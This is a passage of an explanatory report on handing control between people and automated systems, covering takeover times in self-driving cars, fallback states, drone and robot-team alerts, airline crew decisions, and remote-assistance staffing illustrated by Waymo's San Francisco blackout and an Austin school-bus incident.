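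### Backup hardware, graceful degradation and graceful extensibility

If the radar fails on the earlier example's self-steering ferry with a supervisor ashore, and an identical backup takes over, the passengers notice nothing. If there is no backup, the ferry can slow down until it can stop within the distance its cameras cover. It will run late but still avoid other boats. This is graceful degradation, in which a system gives up performance or less important functions in a planned order and keeps the essential ones.

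Both responses work because someone foresaw a broken radar. Now suppose a storm sets forty boats adrift across the route, which nobody planned for. The supervisor phones the harbour master, borrows a tug to clear a path and sends a retired captain aboard to steer. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), the systems engineer David Woods calls this capacity graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when events push a system to or beyond the limit of what it can handle. In slides the FAA published in 2022, Woods contrasts it with robustness, which covers disruptions that engineers have modelled well.

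The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse in performance at the boundary. In the lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods complains that brittleness has hampered autonomous systems for decades while people expect the next advance in AI to cure it. His examples are the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and a collapse of the Texas energy supply. Neither was mainly a failure of an autonomous machine, so they support his general idea better than his doubts about AI. Better software moves the boundary outwards, and a current AI system might well find a way through the drifting boats, but it could not borrow the tug unless the company had authorised it to.

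Designers cannot write procedures for events they don't foresee, but they can provide the resources people will need to respond, such as a spare supervisor, a manual steering position, a contract with a tug company and permission to depart from the plan.

### The steps of a handover

Consider a car that drives itself on motorways while the person in the driver's seat reads. Roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings, which the car needs. The handover has six steps:

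1. The car detects that it is about to leave its operating domain.
2. It alerts the driver.
3. The driver puts down the book, looks up, and works out where the lanes and the other vehicles are.
4. The driver decides whether to brake, change lanes or carry on.
5. The driver acts.
6. The car and the driver confirm which of them is now driving.

If the car misses the problem at step 1, none of the other steps happen. Steps 3 to 5 can happen out of order, because people may grab the wheel before they understand the scene.

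Designers can easily forget to include a step for confirming who has control during a handover. Between pilots, one says "I have control" and the other replies "you have control". As Air France Flight 447 fell towards the Atlantic, one pilot took over the controls and the other took them back almost at once without saying so.

### How long people take to respond

The largest review of takeover times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 520 average times from 129 studies. People took 2.72 seconds on average to start steering, braking or pressing a button after a request or a critical event. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending partly on what people were doing and how much warning they had:

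| Difference between conditions | Change in average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice should concern designers most, because participants often take over several times in one experiment, whereas a real driver may be doing so for the first time in months. The experimental averages are therefore probably optimistic.

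How quickly people respond depends on how much time they have, so 2.72 seconds is not a physical limit. People with more time use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. A very quick response may be a sign of danger, and some studies found that people under time pressure braked or steered too hard.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time limit. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, and the averages leave out people who never responded. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, including those who have fallen asleep. Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment in which 26 drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at a simulated 70 miles per hour when nothing was urgent. A car at that speed travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

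Drivers of real cars have taken over faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. But these were probably test drivers who were watching the road and expecting trouble, so their times are little help in predicting how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

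The review describes an experiment in which younger drivers who were reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these times followed a log-normal distribution, which is often used to model such tails, one driver in a hundred would take longer than 9.6 seconds and one in a thousand longer than 13.8 seconds.

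### Why the first reaction is not control

Researchers commonly stop timing a driver's takeover when the driver turns the steering wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way. These actions show that the driver has begun to drive, but not that the driver has understood the road or made the right choice.

In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that people took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane after automated driving ended. The drivers were in control throughout that period and would have counted as having taken over within the first few seconds.

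The figure of 27 seconds for recovery from a secondary task, sometimes cited in discussions of handover, comes from a study of manual rather than automated driving, *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2015). In it, 257 people drove ordinary cars through a residential area with a 25 mph limit while using voice commands to make calls and tune the radio. They also pressed a switch whenever they saw a small red light, which flashed every few seconds at the edge of their vision. Their responses to the light were still slower than normal up to 27 seconds after they had finished using the voice system.

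The slowing was small by the end of the 27-second period. On the curve that Strayer and colleagues fitted to their results, response time fell from about 0.81 seconds just after a voice task to 0.53 seconds at that point. The 27 seconds is therefore how long a slight impairment lasts, not how long a person is unfit to drive. Turrill, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Residual Costs of Multitasking*, found a shorter recovery of about 18 seconds in 65 drivers who had used phone assistants. They suggest that drivers may still have the old task in mind, or may need time to rebuild their situation awareness. A person who has not been driving at all has more awareness to rebuild, so recovery after a handover could take longer than either figure.

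### A time budget

The time budget is the time between the alert and the moment the machine can no longer do the task. Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

Time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is time for what the driver has to do after the first input, such as changing lanes. They calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from the budgets that ten studies recommended. The total, 8.65 seconds, is longer than the seven seconds that many experiments allow and that some researchers had already found too short.

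Even this total may be too low. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one that the researchers had tested, so they could not have discovered that people needed much more. Here is what the figures mean for a car that continues at 70 miles per hour:

| Point in the handover | Seconds | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver's first input | 2.7 | 85 m |
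| The same, plus the average buffer | 8.7 | 270 m |
| First input of the slowest reader in a hundred | 9.6 | 300 m |
| The same, plus the average buffer | 15.6 | 490 m |
| Steady position in the lane | 35 to 40 | 1,100 to 1,250 m |

A car with a good map can warn its driver 40 seconds before it reaches the end of its operating domain, but it cannot give that much warning of a crashed lorry beyond the range of its sensors. The car therefore has to brake or steer by itself to avoid sudden hazards, and the driver can take over afterwards.

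Longer warnings also have drawbacks. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues think outcomes get worse when the time budget is much longer than people need. They favour predicting each driver's takeover time from the traffic and from cameras in the car, then adding a buffer. This is promising, but the predictions must be accurate for slow drivers in particular, and researchers have the least data on them.

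A simpler way to gain time is for the car to slow down as it sounds the alert. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it stops from 70 miles per hour in about 15.6 seconds and 245 metres. The slowest reader in a hundred would just be ready by then, and the car would have travelled half as far as it would at constant speed. A stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous, however, so the car should move towards the hard shoulder while it brakes.

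### Who may start a transfer

Designers can let the person start a transfer, or the machine, or either:

| Who may start it | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | The machine cannot hand over at a bad moment | The person has to notice the problem |
| Only the machine | The person does not have to watch | A fault that the machine cannot detect never leads to a transfer |
| Either | Each can respond to problems the other misses | Both may do the task at once, or neither |

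For most systems, it is best to let either the person or the machine start a handover, provided that the design settles conflicts between them. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, apply this arrangement to emergency drones. A person can take manual control when a drone malfunctions or cannot do a task, and a drone can request help when its confidence is low. They warn of a "tug-of-war" when the person and the machine make competing plans, as happened in the 737 MAX.

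A priority rule for each command would prevent this. For example, anyone might be allowed to stop a drone, but only the person who has confirmed control may send it somewhere new. The machine should also stop trying to carry out its own plan once a higher-priority command overrides it.

A system that asks a person to take over is safer than one that simply disconnects. The autopilot on Flight 447 disconnected without checking that the pilots were ready. A car can keep braking while it waits for the driver to respond. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but its autopilot could at least hold the wings level and the engine power steady while it still has the readings to do so.

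### Drones that reduce their own autonomy

Under adaptive autonomy, a system adjusts how much it decides by itself as conditions change. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for drones that search for people in a river. The vision software gives each possible sighting a confidence score. But it can give wrong answers high scores when a scene is unlike its training images, so the score alone is a poor guide to when a person should help the drone.

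The design therefore adds two checks. One runs the same picture through several randomly reduced versions of the vision model, and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. The other compares the weather, terrain and other features of the scene with those in the training images. If either check gives a bad result, the drone classes its vision as unreliable. It then follows these rules:

| Confidence in the sighting | Vision reliable | Vision unreliable |
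|---|---|---|
| High | Start tracking the person and notify the operator | Send an urgent alert and ask permission to start tracking |
| Medium | Send a low-priority alert and carry on | Send a low-priority alert and carry on |

In one example, a drone's confidence in a sighting is 0.43, above the 0.4 required to start tracking. But it is snowing, and the training images contain too little snow, so the drone refers the sighting to the operator, who can confirm it, reject it or request more pictures. The design also ignores brief fluctuations in confidence, which would help with the school bus problem, where a car keeps sending and withdrawing its request.

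The evidence so far is thin. Abraham and colleagues trained software to recognise weather and used other software to pick out the river and the people in a fire department's video. They had not combined these parts in their drone system or tested the thresholds. They intended the approach for tasks in which people have time to respond.

The rules also apply only after a sighting, so they don't cover a person the drone misses. If snow hides the person completely, the drone reports nothing and flies on. When its vision is unreliable, the drone should alert the operator to the stretch of river it searched badly, so that someone else can search it again.

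### Alerts for a team of robots

In a team of robots, one robot's failure can disrupt another's task much later. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes robots exploring a disaster area mostly out of radio contact. The supervisor gives them conditional instructions, such as to meet another robot at a certain time or rescue any disabled robot they find. When one robot returns with news, the supervisor has to work out quickly what it means for the others.

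The software simulates the remainder of the mission many times using the latest information. If a task fails in a large enough share of the runs, it alerts the supervisor, who can send an available robot with new instructions. In one scenario, losing one robot reduced another's chance of making a planned meeting by 0 to 41%, depending on when and where the first broke down. A busy supervisor would struggle to estimate this effect without help.

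Rare problems need a shortcut, because ordinary simulations seldom produce them. The software forces the event that triggers the problem, then corrects for how unlikely the trigger is:

P(problem) = P(trigger) × P(problem, given the trigger)

The team tried this on a robot that a careless instruction could send into an endless series of failed rescues. They estimated the probability of this at 0.00015 from 20,000 ordinary simulations and at 0.00013 from 500 forced ones. They report a saving of at least a factor of 100, although 20,000 divided by 500 is only 40. An estimate of 0.00015 corresponds to only three occurrences in 20,000 runs, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

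In some cases the software can replace the estimate with a proof that a particular rescue will not happen, because no path through any robot's instructions leads to it. The supervisor can then stop waiting for it.

Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested the software in their own simulator, without human supervisors. They showed that it can find problems in a simulated mission, but not that its alerts would help people make better decisions.

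### Two crews who went beyond the checklist

This kind of software can only warn about tasks that someone has described to it. Two airline crews had to reorganise their work when no checklist fitted the situation.

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32 broke apart a few minutes after the Airbus A380 left Singapore. Fragments damaged wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics, and the cockpit computer displayed a long series of fault messages, each with its own procedure. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, because two extra captains were there to carry out assessments. One pilot flew while others spent about 50 minutes working through the messages, and one went into the cabin to look at the wing.

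The crew rejected some of the computer's procedures for moving fuel because they did not trust the damaged system. Their landing software first indicated that the runway was too short. They found they had entered settings for a wet runway, and the corrected calculation showed 100 metres to spare. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, tested how the aircraft handled before committing to the approach. He later described giving up on the list of what had failed and asking what still worked. All 469 people aboard survived.

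On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, at about 2,800 feet over New York, leaving the crew little time to respond. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that generates electricity, although this step came well down the checklist. This secured power for the flight controls. He also took over the flying, saying "my aircraft", and the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, replied "your aircraft" and turned to the checklist. Its writers had assumed a failure at cruising height, and Skiles got through only about a third of it before they landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived.

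| | Qantas 32 | US Airways 1549 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots in the cockpit | Five | Two |
| Time from failure to landing | About 1 hour 45 minutes | About 3½ minutes |
| Working controls | Reduced, but enough to manoeuvre and land | Normal flight controls, almost no engine power |

Each crew could share the work because at least one person was free to think while another flew. A single pilot on Flight 32 would have had to fly a damaged aircraft while reading fault messages for 50 minutes. A supervisor on the ground would also have had to rely on the damaged aircraft for information, and could not have walked back to look at the wing.

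### The objection that these are selected successes

The selection problem that weakens the Sioux City story also applies to these two flights. Flight 447 had three pilots, working flight controls and more than four minutes, and still crashed. Departing from a checklist can kill people as well as save them. In 2015, the crew of TransAsia Flight 235 in Taiwan lost power in one of their two engines, skipped the cross-checks that the procedure required, and shut down the healthy engine by mistake. The crash killed 43 people.

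Given this objection, designers can't treat the two rescues as evidence of a success rate, but they can still learn from them what a rescue requires. The crashes show that a crew can have enough people, time and working controls and still fail, as both crews did when they misunderstood which parts of their aircraft were working.

Simulators can partly remove the selection problem, because many crews can face the same failure. After the Hudson landing, US investigators had pilots try to fly Flight 1549 back to an airport. Only about half of those who turned at once reached a runway, even though they knew what was coming. In a run that included a 35-second delay for recognising the problem, the pilot did not reach a runway. These results support Sullenberger's choice of the river and suggest that a remote supervisor who needed 35 seconds to understand the situation would have been too late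 to suggest returning to the airport.

### When the machine takes over from a person

Tasks also have to move from people to the machine. A person who has fainted cannot request or confirm a transfer, so the machine has to take over without waiting for a response.

Railways have long used a dead man's control, a handle or pedal that the driver must hold in position to keep the brakes off. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, in Australia, had a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his legs apparently held the pedal in place. The train derailed on a bend, killing seven people. The guard had an emergency brake but did not use it. Many trains now also require the driver to respond to a signal at intervals, which an incapacitated driver cannot do.

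Another approach is for the machine to take over without first diagnosing the person. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried software that takes control when it predicts the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student who had passed out in a hard turn. The software acts only at the last moment, when a conscious pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying.

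A system that has to finish the whole flight cannot wait so long. Garmin's Autoland starts when someone presses a button or when it detects signs of an emergency. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, after a small aircraft lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Autoland engaged, broadcast a message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed safely near Denver. According to the operator, both pilots were conscious and had decided to let the system continue. The message was wrong, but it erred on the side of caution, and the pilots could have retaken control.

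A machine could detect that a pilot is incapacitated sooner than a colleague would, which takes about 90 seconds, but it could still do harm if it often took control from healthy pilots. Designers can reduce this risk by having the machine prompt the pilot for a response and take over only if none comes, and by giving the pilot a simple way to take back control.

### When nobody responds

If nobody answers, the machine has to reach its safe fallback state while it still can. Suppose it will lose the ability to do its task in T seconds and needs F seconds to reach the safe state. It can wait for a person for at most

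W = T − F

A car that has 20 seconds left and needs 8 of them to stop at the roadside can wait 12 seconds for the driver to respond. It then has to begin stopping, even if the driver seems about to respond. International rules for some self-driving cars on motorways generally require them to wait at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before they begin to stop. By the estimate above, nearly one in a hundred drivers who had been reading would still not have touched the controls after 10 seconds.

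The fallback must also work after the failure that triggers it. A drone that returns home when it loses its radio link needs working navigation, so if the same fault has disabled both, it should land where it is. A fallback that needs a remote supervisor's approval will not work when the network is down or a whole fleet needs help at once.

Stopping creates a task for someone else. A car stopped on a hard shoulder is still in some danger from passing traffic, and its passengers may get out. It should therefore transmit its position and reason for stopping when it begins to brake, so that the person collecting it can set off sooner.

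## Staffing remote supervision of a fleet

A driverless vehicle that stops and reports its position needs someone to receive the message, and that person may be supervising dozens of other vehicles. Companies try to ensure that a slow answer delays a vehicle without endangering it. Aurora, an American operator of driverless lorries, requires a lorry to stay safe if no remote assistant responds, for example by pulling off the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

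A vehicle that waits safely can still block a street, so the company has to employ enough assistants to answer promptly, including on days when many vehicles need help at once.

### How Waymo's cars get advice

Waymo calls its remote assistants agents. They do not watch the cars continuously, and only answer questions. An exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The car encounters something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do so even if it could confidently carry on.
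2. Software assigns the question to a free agent who is certified to answer that kind.
3. The car remains in control and keeps working on the problem.
4. The agent answers, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
5. The car checks the suggestion against what it detects, and follows or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a question from another car.

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked several companies about remote assistance, Waymo said that its agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average. The cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

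A more senior Waymo team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo had assigned a remote agent to make the call that a driver would have made.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time. The fleet had 3,000 cars and drove over four million miles a week, so there was about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad.

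At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. If the remote agent takes ten seconds to study the scene, the car could travel another 134 metres. The agent's thinking time therefore matters far more than the signal delay to Manila, and Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

These figures also give an upper bound on how often the cars can need an answer. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate is probably much lower, but Waymo does not publish it.

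### Remote driving at Tesla

Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets remote operators drive a car at up to 10 mph, though they can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less. In its letter to Markey, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort, for when its staff have tried everything else. It can get a car out of a bad position without sending anyone to it.

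Remote driving has also caused crashes. In Houston, a Tesla stopped on a dead-end residential road, and a remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that this was the first crash for which Tesla listed the driver as remote in its filings to the US road safety regulator. Two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, also involved remote intervention.

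Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from these incidents because Tesla has not published how often its staff drive remotely. But the Houston car had already stopped, and the remote operator who was supposed to rescue it caused the damage. Communication delay was probably not the main cause, since a car at 2 mph moves only about 22 centimetres in a quarter of a second. The operator may have misjudged the slope, which is hard to see on a flat screen and impossible to feel remotely.

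Remote driving also takes more staff, since each moving vehicle needs a person's full attention. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that delays rose steeply when there were fewer than about 0.6 remote drivers per lorry. By comparison, Waymo has 0.023 agents per car. The simulated drivers drove whole journeys, so the gap would be smaller for a company that drives remotely only to recover stuck cars.

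### What seven companies would not disclose

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask how often their vehicles used remote assistance, and in what proportion of cases the person's input changed the vehicle's plan. All seven had replied by late March, but none had given either figure. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, presents the findings and accuses the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency".

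Waymo called the request rates trade secrets and argued that the number of requests is not material to how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most questions themselves. May Mobility replied that companies count these events differently, so the numbers could mislead. Motional gave a partial answer, saying that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. The drop is encouraging, but these figures are shares of the total, so they do not show how far the total has fallen.

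Waymo is right that a request for help is not a sign of danger. But Markey also asked how often the answer to a request changes what the car does, and Waymo's objection does not apply to that figure. Outsiders would need it to judge how much of the cars' good crash record depends on people. If the figure is commercially sensitive, the companies could give it to a regulator in confidence.

They were more forthcoming about communication delays:

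| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to person, 80 back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, but they still treat the range of reported delays as evidence of serious risk. This is the weakest part of their case, because a stationary car that waits several seconds for advice loses little by waiting another tenth of a second. Delay matters much more for remote driving, and Tesla, the only one of the seven companies to report letting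 its staff drive cars remotely, gave no figure for its delay.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines a person can handle with a measure called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula that it credits to Olsen and Goodrich:

Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to deal with the machine. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise ten robots.

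*Reverse to Advance* (2026) and *FleetScape* (2026) show how to make such estimates from measured times. *FleetScape* used trial runs to estimate how many inspection drones to give each pilot in an experiment. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs after charging, which took the pilot about five seconds. The others took about 38 seconds if the pilot flew the drone by hand and 51 if the pilot planned a new route. The average interaction therefore took between 22 and 28 seconds, which gives a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

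Earlier experiments gave similar numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study of simulated search robots in which adding more than about eight per person brought diminishing returns. The researchers suspected that this limit depended heavily on the task, which must be true if one Waymo agent can serve 43 cars. A car that needs 30 seconds of help once an hour has a fan-out of 120, meaning that one person could in theory serve 120 such cars.

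Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that the machines need help one at a time. A person supervising 120 such cars has no spare time, so whenever two need help at once, one has to wait. In *Reverse to Advance*, an operator looking after ten laboratory robots would be busy only 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. But the paper warns that these averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once.

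### From averages to queues

Suppose that each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. These rates are assumptions, since Waymo does not publish its own. The average number of busy agents is

cars × requests per car per hour × hours per answer = 3,000 × 1 × 1/120 = 25

Twenty-five agents would not be enough, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. If requests arrive independently and answer times vary widely around their average, as queueing theory usually assumes, 78% of requests would have to wait with 26 agents, and the average wait would be about 23 seconds. With 30 agents, only 25% would wait, and the average would be 1.5 seconds. With 70 agents, a car would almost never have to wait.

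If something makes every car in a fleet of 3,000 request help three times an hour, the fleet sends 9,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 75 agents busy. Seventy agents can answer only 8,400, so the backlog grows by 600 an hour. After an hour, a car joining the queue waits more than four minutes.

The example simplifies several things, and some of them matter a great deal:

- It counts every car as on the road and every agent as able to answer every question. Some cars are charging, and some agents lack the certification.
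- It treats 30 seconds as fixed. Unfamiliar scenes probably take longer, so answers may slow down just when requests increase.
- It assumes that cars keep sending new requests while they wait. If they don't, the backlog stops growing once about 200 cars are waiting or getting an answer, because the remaining 2,800 send only 8,400 requests an hour.
- It ignores what stopped cars do to traffic. A car that blocks a junction can trap others, which then ask for help too.

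The third point makes the example look less severe, but only at that request rate. If each car made six requests an hour, the backlog would level off only after about 1,600 cars had stopped, more than half the fleet.

Agents can fall behind even when the hourly average is low. Suppose that a power cut makes 300 cars ask at the same moment. This adds only two and a half hours of work, but if all 70 agents are free and each answer takes exactly 30 seconds, the last 20 cars get their answers after two and a half minutes. To answer a batch within a chosen time, a company needs about

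agents = requests in the batch × time per answer / longest acceptable wait

Handling 300 requests with a limit of one minute takes 150 agents. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) works out the staffing needed when driverless vehicles request help in large batches like this. Its method calculates the probability that demand will exceed what the staff can handle, which is a better target for a company than the average number of busy agents.

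The staffing problem grows with the fleet. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. If an emergency stopped the vehicles and they all needed a remote driver at once, those operators would face 147,000 requests, nearly eight each.

### The San Francisco blackout

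On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human agent to confirm that they may go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

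The day can be reconstructed from two filings to California's utilities regulator. Waymo (2026) is the company's own, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) was submitted on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights fail, and the cars cope |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
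| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

In the area affected by the blackout, 829 Waymo cars operated at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so the accounts that reported nearly 1,600 stalled cars confused stops with cars. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the others people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic jams caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

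Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times to report the cars that were waiting for agents. They spent over two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had lengthened the wait for both the cars and the dispatchers.

The total amount of work does not explain the backlog. Waymo has not published how many confirmations its cars requested, but if all 7,000 crossings needed one and each took 30 seconds, the work would total 58 hours. Seventy agents could do that in 50 minutes. Spread over the six hours before Waymo suspended its service, it would have kept about ten people busy. The requests must therefore have been far more concentrated in time, taken much longer than 30 seconds to answer, or gone to only a few qualified agents. The agents also had to help cars in other cities.

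In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests badly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He noticed that some of the stopped Waymos were blocking others. Answering the oldest request first does not help if another car is blocking that one, so agents may need to see the whole jam and clear it in order. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

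Managers could have acted sooner, but the design contributed too. A car that waits in a junction for a remote supervisor to answer has not reached a safe fallback state, even if nothing hits it. According to Smith, a vehicle that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not deserve to be called level 4. If a car had to pull out of traffic before requesting help, a slow answer would mostly inconvenience its passengers.

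### What Waymo changed

Waymo has made two changes that address the spike. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so that managers can respond earlier. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces how often they request confirmation.

The second change should help more, because it removes requests instead of answering them faster. It also removes a human check from many crossings. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. The company could keep up with them when a single car met a broken light, but the blackout showed that it could not when hundreds of cars did so at once. If the cars handle dark signals well alone, as most of the 7,000 crossings suggest, dropping some confirmations is reasonable.

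But the change applies only to power cuts. The July fireworks and the November floods stopped cars for other reasons, and Waymo cannot write a rule for every event that affects the whole fleet.

Zoox described a more general remedy in its letter to Markey. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are, and if they become overloaded it can bring in more people, transfer requests to another centre or put fewer cars on the road. The queueing example shows how far the last step would have to go:

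largest fleet = agents / (requests per car per hour × hours per answer)

If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can support 8,400 cars when each car makes one request an hour, 2,800 at three requests and 1,400 at six. A fleet of 3,000 would therefore have to take 200 cars off the road at three requests an hour and 1,600 at six. Managers need to start withdrawing cars before the queue forms, because the cars have to return through the same junctions where the traffic lights are out. In San Francisco, the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service.

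Waymo apologised at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, its managers said they had not cancelled trips at once because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return. Both are understandable reasons to wait on an ordinary day, but a rule agreed in advance, such as suspending new trips when the average wait passes one minute, would have spared managers from weighing them during the emergency.

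The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports from the hearing that Waymo had trained its hotline staff further and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. City officials and the company agreed that firefighters should not have to clear away its cars. Waymo would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, when it would have more capacity to respond, or its ratio of remote operators to cars, though two weeks earlier it had published the two numbers needed to calculate a worldwide ratio. A city planning for an earthquake would need more than the worldwide ratio, including how many agents can handle its streets and how many more the company can call in.

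The city's agencies asked California to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In May the state's utilities regulator asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams and how it communicates with passengers, and the regulator approved its expansion in August, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026). The regulator reviewed written procedures but did not test whether they would work with several hundred cars stopped during a power outage.

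### The wrong answer in Austin

A company with enough agents still has to consider what happens when one of them gives a vehicle bad advice. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but in his report he doubts this because of an incident involving a school bus in Austin.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of investigation HWY26FH007, describes how an empty Waymo passed a school bus on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped on a four-lane street at about 7.55 am, on a clear morning, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms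 were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered. The agent did no worse than those drivers at the scene, but a company that uses a person as a check needs that person to do better than they did.

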